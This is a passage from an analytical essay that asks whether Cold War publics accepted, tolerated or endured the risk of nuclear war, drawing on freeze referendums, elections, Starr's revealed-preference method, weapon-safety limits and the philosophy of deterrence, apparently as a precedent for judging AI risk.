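The first mass protests were against nuclear tests. In the late 1950s, scientists found that milk and children's teeth contained radioactive fallout from the tests. Campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States in 1957 and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain the following year. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by thousands of scientists. On 1 November 1961, tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest called Women Strike for Peace.

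The 1963 treaty ended most of the fallout but not the arms race, and the movement shrank. The title of Boyer (1984), *From Activism to Apathy*, sums up the American public's attitude to nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980. The timing suggests that many protesters had objected mainly to the fallout, a harm already reaching their children, and were more willing to accept the risk of war.

Opposition revived around a proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, that the United States and the Soviet Union simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) describes how she persuaded peace activists to stop asking for a unilateral halt, arguing that "the great majority of the American people" would support one that bound both countries. Fiske reports that in surveys 77 per cent of Americans favoured a mutual freeze, with little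 difference by sex, age, income or education, but that the typical person opposed a unilateral one.

On 12 June 1982, about a million people marched through New York to a rally in Central Park, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn, voters approved a nuclear freeze in eight of the nine states that voted on it in November, in the District of Columbia and in 29 cities and counties, by an average of 60 to 40, according to *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982). Wisconsin, which voted in September, was the first state to pass such a measure, according to Ballotpedia, an online reference work on American elections.

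| State | Voted yes | What the measure asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (September) | 75.8% | Tell the president and Congress that voters supported negotiating a mutual moratorium and reductions |
| New Jersey | 66.0% | A mutual freeze, with the savings spent on human services and tax cuts |
| Rhode Island | 58.7% | A presidential proposal to the Soviet Union for a mutual, verifiable freeze |
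| California | 52.3% | A letter from the governor urging the US government to propose a mutual, verifiable halt |
| Arizona | 45.1% | A letter from the governor in favour of a halt by both countries, and an annual "Peace Sunday" |

The campaign group Nukewatch counts about 18 million votes on the freeze that autumn, 10.7 million of them in favour. About 65 million people voted in the congressional elections that November, so 18 million is a little over a quarter of those who turned out and about a tenth of all adults. Common Dreams describes it as a third of the American electorate, which seems too high. It was still a very large number of people to vote on nuclear policy. Edward Markey, a congressman who supported the freeze, later called it the closest the country had come to "a national plebiscite on nuclear arms control".

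The wording of the measures limits what we can learn from the votes. According to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, New Jersey's question offered lower taxes as well as a freeze, which may have won extra votes. None of the five measures in the table asked voters to give up deterrence. A freeze would have left tens of thousands of existing warheads in place, and a false alarm could have started a nuclear war as easily as before. The result was closest in California, which cast about two-fifths of all the votes on the freeze. President Reagan opposed the freeze on the grounds that, in the words of The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*, it would lock the United States into "a position of inferiority".

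The measures also did not bind anyone in Washington. According to the official summary in the archive of the law school UC Law SF (1982), the California measure required only that the governor write to the president and other officials. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reprints the New Jersey ballot, under which a state official would send the result to the president and the leaders of Congress within 20 days. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution, but the Senate rejected one. Americans could express an opinion about the arms race but had no direct means of stopping it, and a mutual freeze also needed Soviet agreement.

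### Elections and arms control

Elections are the best evidence that people agreed to live with the risk. Americans chose a president committed to nuclear deterrence in every Cold War election. In 1984, two years after the freeze votes, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze but did not propose giving up deterrence.

British voters had a starker choice in the general election of June 1983, when the Labour Party promised a non-nuclear defence policy. Labour won 27.6 per cent of the vote, its lowest share since 1918. The Conservatives and the alliance of Liberals and Social Democrats, which both opposed unilateral disarmament, together won about 68 per cent. The result had other causes, including Labour's split in 1981 and the government's victory in the Falklands War, so it was not simply a referendum on nuclear weapons. But Labour lost again in 1987 with a similar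 policy, and dropped it in 1989. At the very least, most British voters did not think the risk of nuclear war was a good enough reason to elect a party that promised to disarm unilaterally.

Surveys of the same period help explain how people could support both a freeze and deterrence. Yankelovich and Doble's *Public mood* (1984) found that most Americans thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war, and no longer saw the Soviet Union in black and white. Most opposed communism but did not want to deal assertively with the Soviets. The article concluded that the public was ready for more far-reaching arms control.

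Four years later, Yankelovich took part in another study that combined polling with month-long forums and educational programmes in four cities. The Los Angeles Times' *Shift Found in American View of Soviets* reports that most Americans were sceptical of the Soviet Union and wanted a cautious approach that kept the United States militarily strong. Such forums are better evidence of considered agreement than a telephone poll, because participants have time to learn about the subject. The study is therefore serious evidence against the view that Americans supported a strong defence only because they had never thought about the danger, though it does not show what they would have thought if they had known about B-59 or Petrov.

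Governments also had to show voters that they were trying to reduce the danger. Scouras notes that the fear of war behind arms control also served to justify very different policies. Even Reagan, who opposed the freeze, could not present the existing risk as acceptable. When he announced his plan for a defence against missiles in March 1983, he said its only purpose was to find ways "to reduce the danger of nuclear war".

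Arms control is evidence against public acceptance of the risk of nuclear war, but it was often meant to make deterrence safer, not to reject it. The clearest case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences so tightly that most American and Soviet cities had none. The two governments agreed to leave their own citizens exposed because they thought neither side would strike first if both remained open to retaliation. This is how people act when they tolerate a risk for a benefit, but only a small group of officials and legislators made the decision.

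### People without a vote

Most of the people at risk could not take part in these elections. The United States, Britain and France together had about 7 per cent of the world's population in the mid-1980s. Soviet citizens faced much the same danger as Americans, but could not vote for an opposition party or read an independent newspaper. When some Muscovites founded an unofficial peace group in 1982, the authorities harassed its members and confined one of its founders, Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital.

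The citizens of some non-nuclear states had a partial say. In March 1983 West Germans kept in office a government that supported hosting new American missiles, despite very large protests. In 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government that barred nuclear-armed ships from their ports. Each country could decide whether to take part in an alliance's nuclear plans, but not whether the superpowers went to war. Countries outside both alliances had even less influence, and neutrality could not protect them from the consequences of a war. In 1983 a group of American scientists argued that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool much of the northern hemisphere and ruin harvests in countries that no missile had hit. Later researchers disputed how severe this effect would be, but fallout and the collapse of trade would also have harmed neutral countries.

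Many of these states objected openly. In 1961 the United Nations General Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons a violation of the UN Charter, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against the declaration, and it had no practical effect on their arsenals.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is weak evidence that the non-nuclear states that joined it consented to the risk. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers, but it also committed them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, so a state that signed on that understanding agreed to a temporary arrangement at most. Many states also had good reasons to sign besides approval of the superpowers' arsenals, such as preventing their neighbours from building the bomb.

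### Accepted, tolerated or endured

People thought nuclear war was a real possibility and supported agreements to reduce the danger, so it is wrong to say that the public as a whole accepted the risk.

The word "tolerated" is more accurate for the Western democracies. Many voters there had a roughly realistic idea of the chance of war, could choose between parties, and preferred deterrence to disarming alone. Their confidence that somebody was controlling the danger was less well founded, because governments had withheld some of the best evidence to the contrary. We would not call a patient's consent to an operation informed if the surgeon had hidden several near disasters, even if the patient had guessed the death rate correctly. Other Westerners thought that war was likely and that nothing they did would matter. They endured the risk rather than tolerated it, as did nearly everyone in the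 Soviet Union and most people in non-nuclear states.

Defenders of the precedent argument can still point to the Western voters who supported deterrence. But most of those voters also wanted a nuclear freeze, which suggests they thought the danger was higher than deterrence required. They tolerated the risk they believed was necessary to deter the Soviet Union, which may have been much smaller than the risk they actually lived with.

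## Whether behaviour reveals a standard of acceptable risk

The precedent argument's third premise is that what a society has tolerated shows its standard for risks of that kind. Many Western voters of the 1980s wanted a nuclear freeze but still elected governments that relied on deterrence. Under this premise, the deterrence they tolerated is better evidence of their standard than the freeze they wanted. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the engineer who proposed limits for civil nuclear power, based a general method on the same idea.

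### Starr's scale

Starr wanted to know how much risk of accidental death a society will put up with in return for a technology's benefits. Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, reasoned that societies had reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost by trial and error, correcting their mistakes as they went. If so, accident statistics record what people find acceptable. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as driving and flying, put a money value on each activity's benefit, and looked for a pattern. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list three results:

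1. People accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
2. The death rate from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks.
3. The acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable.

Suppose the annual probability of nuclear war was 1 per cent and a war would have killed half of all Americans. Each American would then have had a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in one each year. Disease, Starr's yardstick, killed a little under 1 per cent of Americans a year in the 1960s. On these rough assumptions, the risk from nuclear war would have been more than half as large.

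That is very high for an involuntary risk. Starr's proposed upper bound for nuclear power was 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, and the risk from nuclear war was 50 times that. Even if the annual probability of war was 0.1 per cent, the lowest official estimate, the risk was five times the bound. Starr also proposed a much lower target for reactor designers. Khlaaf and Myers West quote two different figures for this target, 1 in 100 million a year and 1 in 10 million, but the nuclear war risk was at least 50,000 times either figure.

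Starr's method infers the standard of acceptable risk from the risks people live with, and Americans lived with the risk of nuclear war, so it doesn't follow that this risk was unacceptable by his standard. A defender of deterrence can also say that the benefit was unusually large. Under the cube rule, a risk 50 times as high needs a benefit only 3.7 times as large, and anyone who thinks deterrence kept the country free could easily claim that much. Starr's scale therefore can't show whether the nuclear risk was acceptable until somebody has estimated the benefit of deterrence.

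Starr placed one war on his scale, the Vietnam War. He assumed that society expected some long-range benefit from it, and found that its risk was close to the average risk from disease. But the risk depends on whether we count only the troops or all Americans. In 1968, the worst year, about 17,000 Americans died in Vietnam. That was around 3 per cent of the American troops there, which is several times the death rate from disease. As a share of all Americans, it was less than 0.01 per cent, or about a hundredth of the disease rate. A nuclear war would have endangered the whole population, as the Vietnam War endangered the troops.

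### How much the pattern depends on the data

Otway and Cohen tried to reproduce Starr's results from his data. Starr had based the cube rule partly on miners' wages, which seemed to rise with the danger of the work. Because most of a miner's wage pays for the labour rather than the danger, Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as the basic wage. The remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk, so the cube rule no longer fit. They also found that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, even though the smaller mines had higher accident rates.

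The curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Nobody had assigned a benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. In the best fit to the other three, acceptable risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with the 1.8 power for voluntary risks. The two fitted curves cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks cannot be 1,000 at every level of benefit.

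Starr's money values also depended heavily on the method used to estimate them. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method, based on the industry's output, gives about $100. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

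Starr had attached caveats to his figures, and Otway and Cohen mainly blame readers who treated the figures as laws of behaviour. They accept that people give some weight to benefits when they face a risk, but doubt that any simple formula describes how. Without a formula, the Cold War cannot provide a level of acceptable risk that applies to a technology with different benefits.

### What a choice has to be like to reveal a preference

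Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist who worked with Slovic and Lichtenstein on the risk surveys, and his co-authors questioned whether behaviour would reveal people's preferences about risk even if Starr's curves were right. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they argued that inferring preferences from behaviour assumes people understand the risks they run and have real alternatives. A car buyer who does not know that a safer design is possible, or cannot find one for sale, reveals little by buying what is there. The method also assumes that past arrangements are worth repeating, so any injustice or mistake in them becomes part of the standard.

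There was already evidence that people misjudge risks. In *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked college students which cause of death was more common in each of 106 pairs. Asthma killed about 21 times as many Americans as tornadoes, but only 42 per cent of the students chose asthma. Strokes killed nearly twice as many as all accidents, but only 20 per cent chose strokes. The students tended to overestimate the frequency of causes they had often come across in the news or in their own lives.

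The same paper reports that the American government had spent more than $10 billion on flood control since 1936, yet average yearly losses kept rising, apparently because dams made people on flood plains feel safe enough to build more. Residents tended to treat the largest flood they remembered as the largest they needed to worry about. Somebody who applied Starr's method to such a valley would conclude from the building there that residents accepted the risk of a great flood, when many of them had never imagined one. People who had lived through decades without nuclear war could make the same mistake as those residents.

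The Cold War only partly meets Fischhoff's conditions. Americans had a fair idea of how likely a nuclear war was, but not of how close some accidents had come to causing one. In 1983, British people could vote for a party that offered unilateral nuclear disarmament, but no voter could choose a world in which both sides had disarmed. Starr recognised that authorities or dogma can distort how far people accept involuntary risks, which is a serious qualification here because governments spent decades defending the risk of nuclear war.

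Supporters of revealed preference can reply that surveys are unreliable too. Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which people compared two gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a modest chance of a large prize. Most people chose the first but put a higher price on the second, and the result was the same in a Las Vegas casino. In another experiment, people put the chance that a student would major in journalism at 21 per cent. When the question added that he would then become unhappy and switch to engineering, the average answer rose to 41 per cent, though a series of events can't be more likely than the first event alone. People might therefore give a higher probability of nuclear war when a survey question describes in detail how it could start.

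Behaviour also has consequences for the person who acts, unlike answers to a survey. A voter who helps to elect a disarming government has to live under it, so the British election of 1983 deserves more weight than any opinion poll on unilateral disarmament. But this is mostly a reason not to rely on surveys alone. If people misjudge how likely something is, the error affects their choices as well as their answers. People's choices during the Cold War are good evidence of what they preferred, given the options they had and the facts they knew, but poor evidence of whether they accepted a risk whose details governments kept from them.

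### Limits on accidental explosions

Neither voters nor the government ever set a limit on the risk of nuclear war, but American officials did set limits on a related risk, that one of their own weapons would explode by accident. *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapon accidents, describes the earliest of these limits, which were less strict than we might expect.

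In 1955 an Army study of natural disasters in the United States over the previous fifty years proposed that accidental nuclear explosions should be no more frequent than earthquakes, floods and tornadoes that did similar damage. Starr used the same kind of reasoning fourteen years later, but the Army's version had its own weakness, because nobody chooses how often earthquakes happen. In 1957 the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which managed nuclear weapons for the military, proposed limits on the risk of accidental explosion for each weapon in storage, and higher limits for weapons in use.

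The physicist Carl Walske set the strictest limits in 1968, when he chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission. These limits applied to new weapon designs and covered the period before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it to be armed.

| Limit | What it covered | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Army, 1955 | An atomic bomb exploding by accident in the United States | 1 in 125 a year |
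| Army, 1955 | A hydrogen bomb exploding by accident in the United States | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Special Weapons Project, 1957 | One hydrogen bomb exploding in storage | 1 in 10 million over a ten-year life |
| Special Weapons Project, 1957 | Any hydrogen bomb exploding, once crews handled and flew them | 1 in 5 a decade |
| Walske, 1968 | One weapon exploding in normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion over its lifetime |
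| Walske, 1968 | One weapon exploding in an accident such as a crash or fire | 1 in 1 million per accident |

The units matter, because a chance of 1 in 10 million per bomb adds up to 1 in 1,000 over a decade for 10,000 stored bombs. The limit of 1 in 5 a decade is about 2.2 per cent a year, and the Army's limit for atomic bombs is 0.8 per cent a year. Both are close to officials' estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war. So in the 1950s military planners were prepared to consider a chance of an accidental explosion about as high as the chance of war, though one explosion would have done far less harm.

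By 1968 a wide gap had opened between the accepted risk of an accidental nuclear explosion and the risk of war. To compare them, we have to convert Walske's limits into an annual probability for the whole arsenal. The United States had about 31,000 warheads in 1967. If each lasted twenty years and just met the limit for normal conditions, the chance of an accidental explosion would have been about 1.6 in a million a year. One serious accident a year involving two bombs would have added 2 in a million, for a total of 3.6 in a million. A 1 per cent annual probability of war is nearly 3,000 times higher.

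### One switch at Goldsboro

The 1961 crash at Goldsboro shows how far the weapons could fall short of such limits. The aircraft carried two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of roughly 4 megatons, more than 200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. As the aircraft broke up, the forces on one bomb pulled out its safety pins, and it began to operate as though the crew had dropped it on a target. Its parachute opened, its timer ran, and a sensor sent a firing signal when it hit the ground. The bomb did not explode, because a switch that the crew had to set to "arm" was still at "safe".

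The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke apart in a muddy field. Searchers found its switch in the "arm" position. Analysts later attributed this to impact damage. Other steps in the bomb's firing sequence had not been completed.

Parker Jones, the Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have armed the first bomb. To meet Walske's limit, a switch that was the only remaining barrier would have to fail in fewer than one in a million such accidents. An official could not show that by pointing out that the switch had prevented this explosion, and the full accident record is too short to show it either. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the usual 5 per cent standard, that record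 rules out only a failure rate above about 9 per cent per accident. Confirming a rate below one in a million by trial alone would take about 3 million accidents without an explosion.

The Goldsboro accident happened seven years before Walske's rules, so it did not break them, but it casts doubt on whether the weapons met the Army's 1955 proposal. If an accident like it happened once a decade and the switch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the annual probability of an explosion was 1 in 10,000, ten times the Army's limit for hydrogen bombs. That is still far below the looser figure of 1 in 5 a decade.

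The contrast between Walske's limits and the risk of war is therefore partly a contrast between a written rule and an actual risk. Even so, officials evidently did not tolerate the same level of danger from everything nuclear, and inferring the American standard from the risk of war alone means using the most permissive figure available. An accidental explosion brought no benefit, and engineers could make one less likely with better switches and less sensitive explosives. Some commanders worried that safety devices would stop weapons from working when needed, but nobody had to give up deterrence to install them. Reducing the risk of war was much harder while an armed adversary remained. That risk may have stayed larger because it was so hard to reduce, in which case its size reflects that difficulty and is not evidence that people found it tolerable in itself.

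### A reported limit for the end of the world

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, may have had a limit on the acceptable risk of a far worse accident. Some of its scientists worried that the heat of an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* traces the limit to the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She wrote that Compton said he would have stopped if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million. It was slightly lower, and the work went on.

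Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, denied this in 1976, saying there had never been such a probability because ignition was impossible. But his denial concerns the size of the risk, and Compton could have named a limit before anyone had finished the calculation. AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set the limit, since he never disputed Buck's article in the three years before he died. His silence is weak evidence, because he may not have thought the article worth correcting, or he may have offered the figure as an illustration that Buck took for a rule.

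If Buck's account is accurate, a 1 per cent annual probability of nuclear war was more than 3,000 times Compton's limit, and the country took that risk every year. The harms differ, because igniting the atmosphere would have left no survivors. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 expected deaths at Compton's limit, counting only people then alive. A 1 per cent annual chance of a war that killed 100 million people comes to a million expected deaths a year. Compton also reportedly told Buck that Nazi rule would be better than a chance of ending humanity, so he kept to a strict limit even while his country was at war with a dangerous enemy.

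Physicists who have set limits for other experiments disagree widely. In 1999 the public worried that a new particle collider in New York State might destroy the Earth. One team put the chance of the most discussed danger at no more than 2 in 100 million, and called this bound "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent objected that it still meant about 120 expected deaths over ten years, and nobody would approve the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. Working from existing radiation limits, he proposed a maximum risk of one in a quadrillion a year. These limits differ by many orders of magnitude, but all are far below the annual risk of nuclear war that officials estimated. They are also the views of a few scientists. The public did not hear of the ignition question until years after the test, so Compton's limit, like Walske's, is not a society's standard.

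### When governments break their own rules

A risk can also persist because a government has failed to do what its citizens would pay for. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this is true of the United States today. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. Shulman and Thornley apply the same test to preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people.

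They describe a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would cut the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least 5 in 9 people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
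3. The Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The lives saved are therefore worth at least $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost even without counting benefits to foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the package worth more than five times its cost. They conclude that the country is "seriously underspending" and blame ignorance of the risks and a lack of incentives. Everybody gains a little from a safer world, but the people who campaign for one bear much of the burden, and politicians win few votes by preventing a disaster that most people do not expect. If they are right, the remaining risk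 is evidence of political failure, and we cannot infer from it that citizens prefer to save the money.

The weakest step is the assumed reduction of 0.1 points, which is a judgement that no trial supports. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures in particular would achieve. But these measures would cost no more than about $10 billion, so by the same arithmetic they would pay for themselves if they lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley use an estimate of 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war over the next century, or about 0.5 per cent a decade, so the measures would need to remove only about 0.3 per cent of that risk.

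American agencies get their value of a life mainly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, so Shulman and Thornley use one kind of revealed preference to argue against another. Otway and Cohen's doubts about miners' wages apply here too. Still, a worker who takes a riskier job for higher pay usually knows something about the danger and could have worked elsewhere, so the worker's choice comes closer to meeting Fischhoff's conditions than a citizen's choice about nuclear war does.

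The calculation covers 2025 to 2035, and we cannot simply apply it to the Cold War. The United States spent trillions of dollars on its nuclear forces, and defenders of deterrence would count that as spending to prevent war. Weapon safety is a better Cold War example of the failure that Shulman and Thornley describe. By the late 1970s engineers had safety devices designed to meet Walske's limits, and fitting them did not require Soviet agreement. But many older weapons stayed in service without them because the military preferred to spend money on things other than replacing or refitting those weapons. Bombers on alert carried one such weapon, a short-range missile, until 1990, when the defence secretary ordered its removal over fears of what a fire might do. Voters had not weighed that risk against the savings because hardly any of them knew about it.

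## Risk run under an adversary's threat

The Pentagon could have fitted safer switches to its bombs without Soviet cooperation, but if it had given up the bombs, the Soviet Union would still have had its own. Defenders of deterrence therefore regard the risk of nuclear war as forced by a rival's threat rather than chosen for a benefit. If they are right, that risk is a precedent only for AI projects that face a similar threat.

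Someone who jumps from a third-floor window to escape a fire runs a forced risk. The jump shows that they feared the fire more than the fall, but not that they would jump from that height if there were no fire.

### What a forced choice reveals

Suppose a government is deciding whether to keep its nuclear deterrent or give it up. The choice depends on five quantities:

- *d* is the annual probability of nuclear war with deterrence.
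- *u* is the annual probability of nuclear war without it.
- *c* is the annual probability that the rival conquers the country if it has no deterrent.
- *N* is the loss from a nuclear war.
- *C* is the loss from conquest, in the same units.

The expected loss each year is *dN* with deterrence and *uN* + *cC* without it. A government that wants the smaller loss should keep the deterrent if:

(*d* − *u*)*N* < *cC*

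The left side is the extra expected loss from war, and the right side is the expected loss from conquest that deterrence prevents. Suppose *d* is 1 per cent, *u* is 0.3 per cent, and the losses from nuclear war and conquest are 100 and 20. The left side is then 0.7, so *c* must be more than 3.5 per cent a year (0.7 ÷ 20). At that rate, the chance of conquest over 45 years is 80 per cent. A government that kept its deterrent on these figures must have been very pessimistic about its rival, or have thought conquest much more than a fifth as bad as nuclear war.

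The table shows how likely conquest would have to be each year for other values of *d* and *C*, with *u* fixed at 0.3 per cent and *N* at 100.

| Loss from conquest | *d* = 0.5% | *d* = 1% | *d* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 14% | 54% |
| 20 | 1% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The decision to keep the deterrent therefore reflects both what the government believes about its rival and how bad it thinks conquest would be, and we cannot separate the two from the decision alone. It does not show that a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war is tolerable in itself. The highest risk this government would run is *u* + *cC*/*N*. With *C* at 20, that is 2.3 per cent a year if the chance of conquest is 10 per cent, and 1 per cent if it is 3.5 per cent. If nobody threatens conquest, *c* is zero, and the same government with the same values would reject any *d*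 above 0.3 per cent. A technology that no rival forces on anyone resembles this last case.

Many defenders of deterrence think that unilateral disarmament would have made nuclear war more likely, so that *u* was higher than *d*. If they are right, the government would keep its weapons even if *c* were zero, because keeping them is less dangerous. We can then infer even less from its choice about how much risk it would tolerate.

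If someone considers nuclear war infinitely bad, no finite loss from conquest can outweigh even a tiny increase in the chance of war, so only *d* and *u* matter in the model. Nelson's mathematical analysis of disarmament reaches a similar result. With infinite losses, preferring disarmament depends on believing that achieving and then maintaining it would be less dangerous than keeping the weapons.

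### Russell and Hook on survival and freedom

The philosopher Bertrand Russell took both sides of this question at different times. In October 1945 he wrote that he would prefer atomic war to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) describes how he spent the next three years urging the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war while only America had the bomb. He reasoned that a small, one-sided nuclear war would be less evil than an immense two-sided war later.

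By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and Russell thought the West should disarm alone if Moscow refused controlled disarmament, even if that led to communist domination. He later said the earlier bombs were "not, of course, nearly as bad as these modern weapons are". His values need not have changed, since *N* had grown enormously while *C* had stayed much the same.

Russell's earlier argument wrongly treated war and Soviet domination as alternatives, since the war he proposed could have brought both. Lackey points out that the United States had no more than fifty atomic bombs in 1948, and that in a mock raid on Dayton, Ohio, that year, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. A preventive war would probably have killed a great many Russians and still left the Red Army in control of Western Europe.

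The American philosopher Sidney Hook attacked Russell's new position in *The New Leader* in 1958. Russell's main argument was that a tyranny eventually ends, whereas extinction is permanent. Hook replied that survival does not justify every sacrifice, and that a West visibly prepared to fight had the best chance of avoiding both war and surrender. In *Partisan Review*, Hook (1962) described the stakes as "the freedom to say 'no' to tyranny". He also doubted that a communist tyranny would end as others had, because a government with the only nuclear weapons on Earth could order a town to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed.

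If Hook was right about that, *C* was much closer to *N* than Russell supposed. Hook also called it "patently absurd" to think that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives, because the balance of terror was already a third. *Quick and the Dead* (1958) had made a similar point during the original debate and expressed hope in imaginative diplomacy. But the balance of terror included the risk of nuclear war, so Hook's alternative was a gamble that war could be avoided. A few months before the Cuban missile crisis, he argued that the balance had lasted so far and that this proved it could continue.

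The political theorist Hannah Arendt raised a different objection to Hook. According to Worldview's *To the Summit-Reluctantly*, she observed that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself, but not for the whole human race. Hook could answer that surrender also makes a choice for others, including people not yet born who would live under the dictatorship. But if nuclear war would end the human race, the two choices are unequal, because nobody could later reverse extinction. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth, though he thinks nuclear war could kill billions.

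### Lackey's ratio and Kavka's rule

In the 1980s, philosophers tried to include the probabilities in the argument. Douglas Lackey compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fire, with the most likely one after American disarmament, in which only the Soviet Union does. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) summarises his finding that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. Judged by lives lost, deterrence is therefore better only if a one-sided attack on a disarmed America is more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence. If *d*, the annual chance of a two-sided war, is 1 per cent, the annual chance of a one-sided attack would have to be above 15 per cent, and Lackey did not believe it was that high.

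The model can include this difference by using a smaller loss, *M*, for the one-sided war. The government then keeps its deterrent if *dN* is less than *uM* + *cC*. If *M* is a fifteenth of *N* and the other figures stay the same, the required chance of conquest rises from 3.5 to 4.9 per cent a year.

One reply is that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have attacked a disarmed West, in which case Lackey's ratio favours deterrence. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of Anthony Kenny's book on the subject, Lackey (1986) criticises Kenny for mentioning this claim twice without answering it. Lackey says it is better to argue that the estimate is false than to say that nobody knows.

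There is little evidence of how Stalin or his successors would have behaved with a nuclear monopoly. The United States had one until 1949 and did not attack, which Hook took as a sign of its defensive aims. But it had few bombs, and Lackey says that when it considered preventive wars in 1948, 1954 and 1964, it decided against them mainly for military reasons. Its restraint is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done.

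Gregory Kavka, another American philosopher, thought nobody knew the numbers well enough for this kind of calculation. He saw the choice as one between a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, and a greater risk of a lesser one, Soviet domination. Under his rule of disaster avoidance, we should minimise the chance of any disaster when the possible disasters are of roughly the same order of severity and we know only which option is more likely to lead to one. He proposed this instead of the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which would favour disarmament even if war were almost impossible and domination almost certain.

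In the model, his rule favours deterrence whenever *d* is less than *u* + *c*. If *d* is 1 per cent and *u* is 0.3 per cent, it favours deterrence when the chance of conquest is above 0.7 per cent a year. The rule in effect sets *C* equal to *N*, so it seems reasonable to someone who thinks conquest is nearly as bad as nuclear war, but far too lenient towards deterrence to someone who thinks conquest is a fifth as bad.

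McMahan (1986) argued for American unilateral nuclear disarmament combined with a non-nuclear defence. He held that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. In the example, disarmament lowers the chance of war by 0.7 percentage points, so he would favour it if the chance of conquest rose by no more than about that much. This threshold is close to Kavka's, so on these figures they disagree mainly about how likely conquest would be. A strong conventional army would make it less likely.

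In the deterrence chapter of *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka compares disarmament only with "minimum deterrence". He does not defend the forces the superpowers actually had, and sets aside their policies at the time as far worse than minimum deterrence. If his argument succeeds, it justifies a much smaller danger than the one people lived with.

### Threatening to do something wrong

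A government can have good reason to fear conquest and still have no right to threaten millions of people. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), Kenny describes a public debate between those who would get rid of nuclear weapons because nobody could use them in a sane or moral war, and those who would keep them because only they can prevent nuclear war. He argues that deterrence is immoral because everyone in the chain of command must be willing to massacre non-combatants if ordered to. In his view, that willingness to commit murder is wrong however unlikely the order is.

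Kavka rejects the principle behind this, that it is always wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. He imagines a nation in the following position:

1. It probably has to intend retaliation against innocent people to prevent a terrible and unjust attack.
2. That intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. The stakes are enormous, and the expected consequences strongly favour having the intention.
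4. Carrying out the retaliation would nevertheless be wrong.

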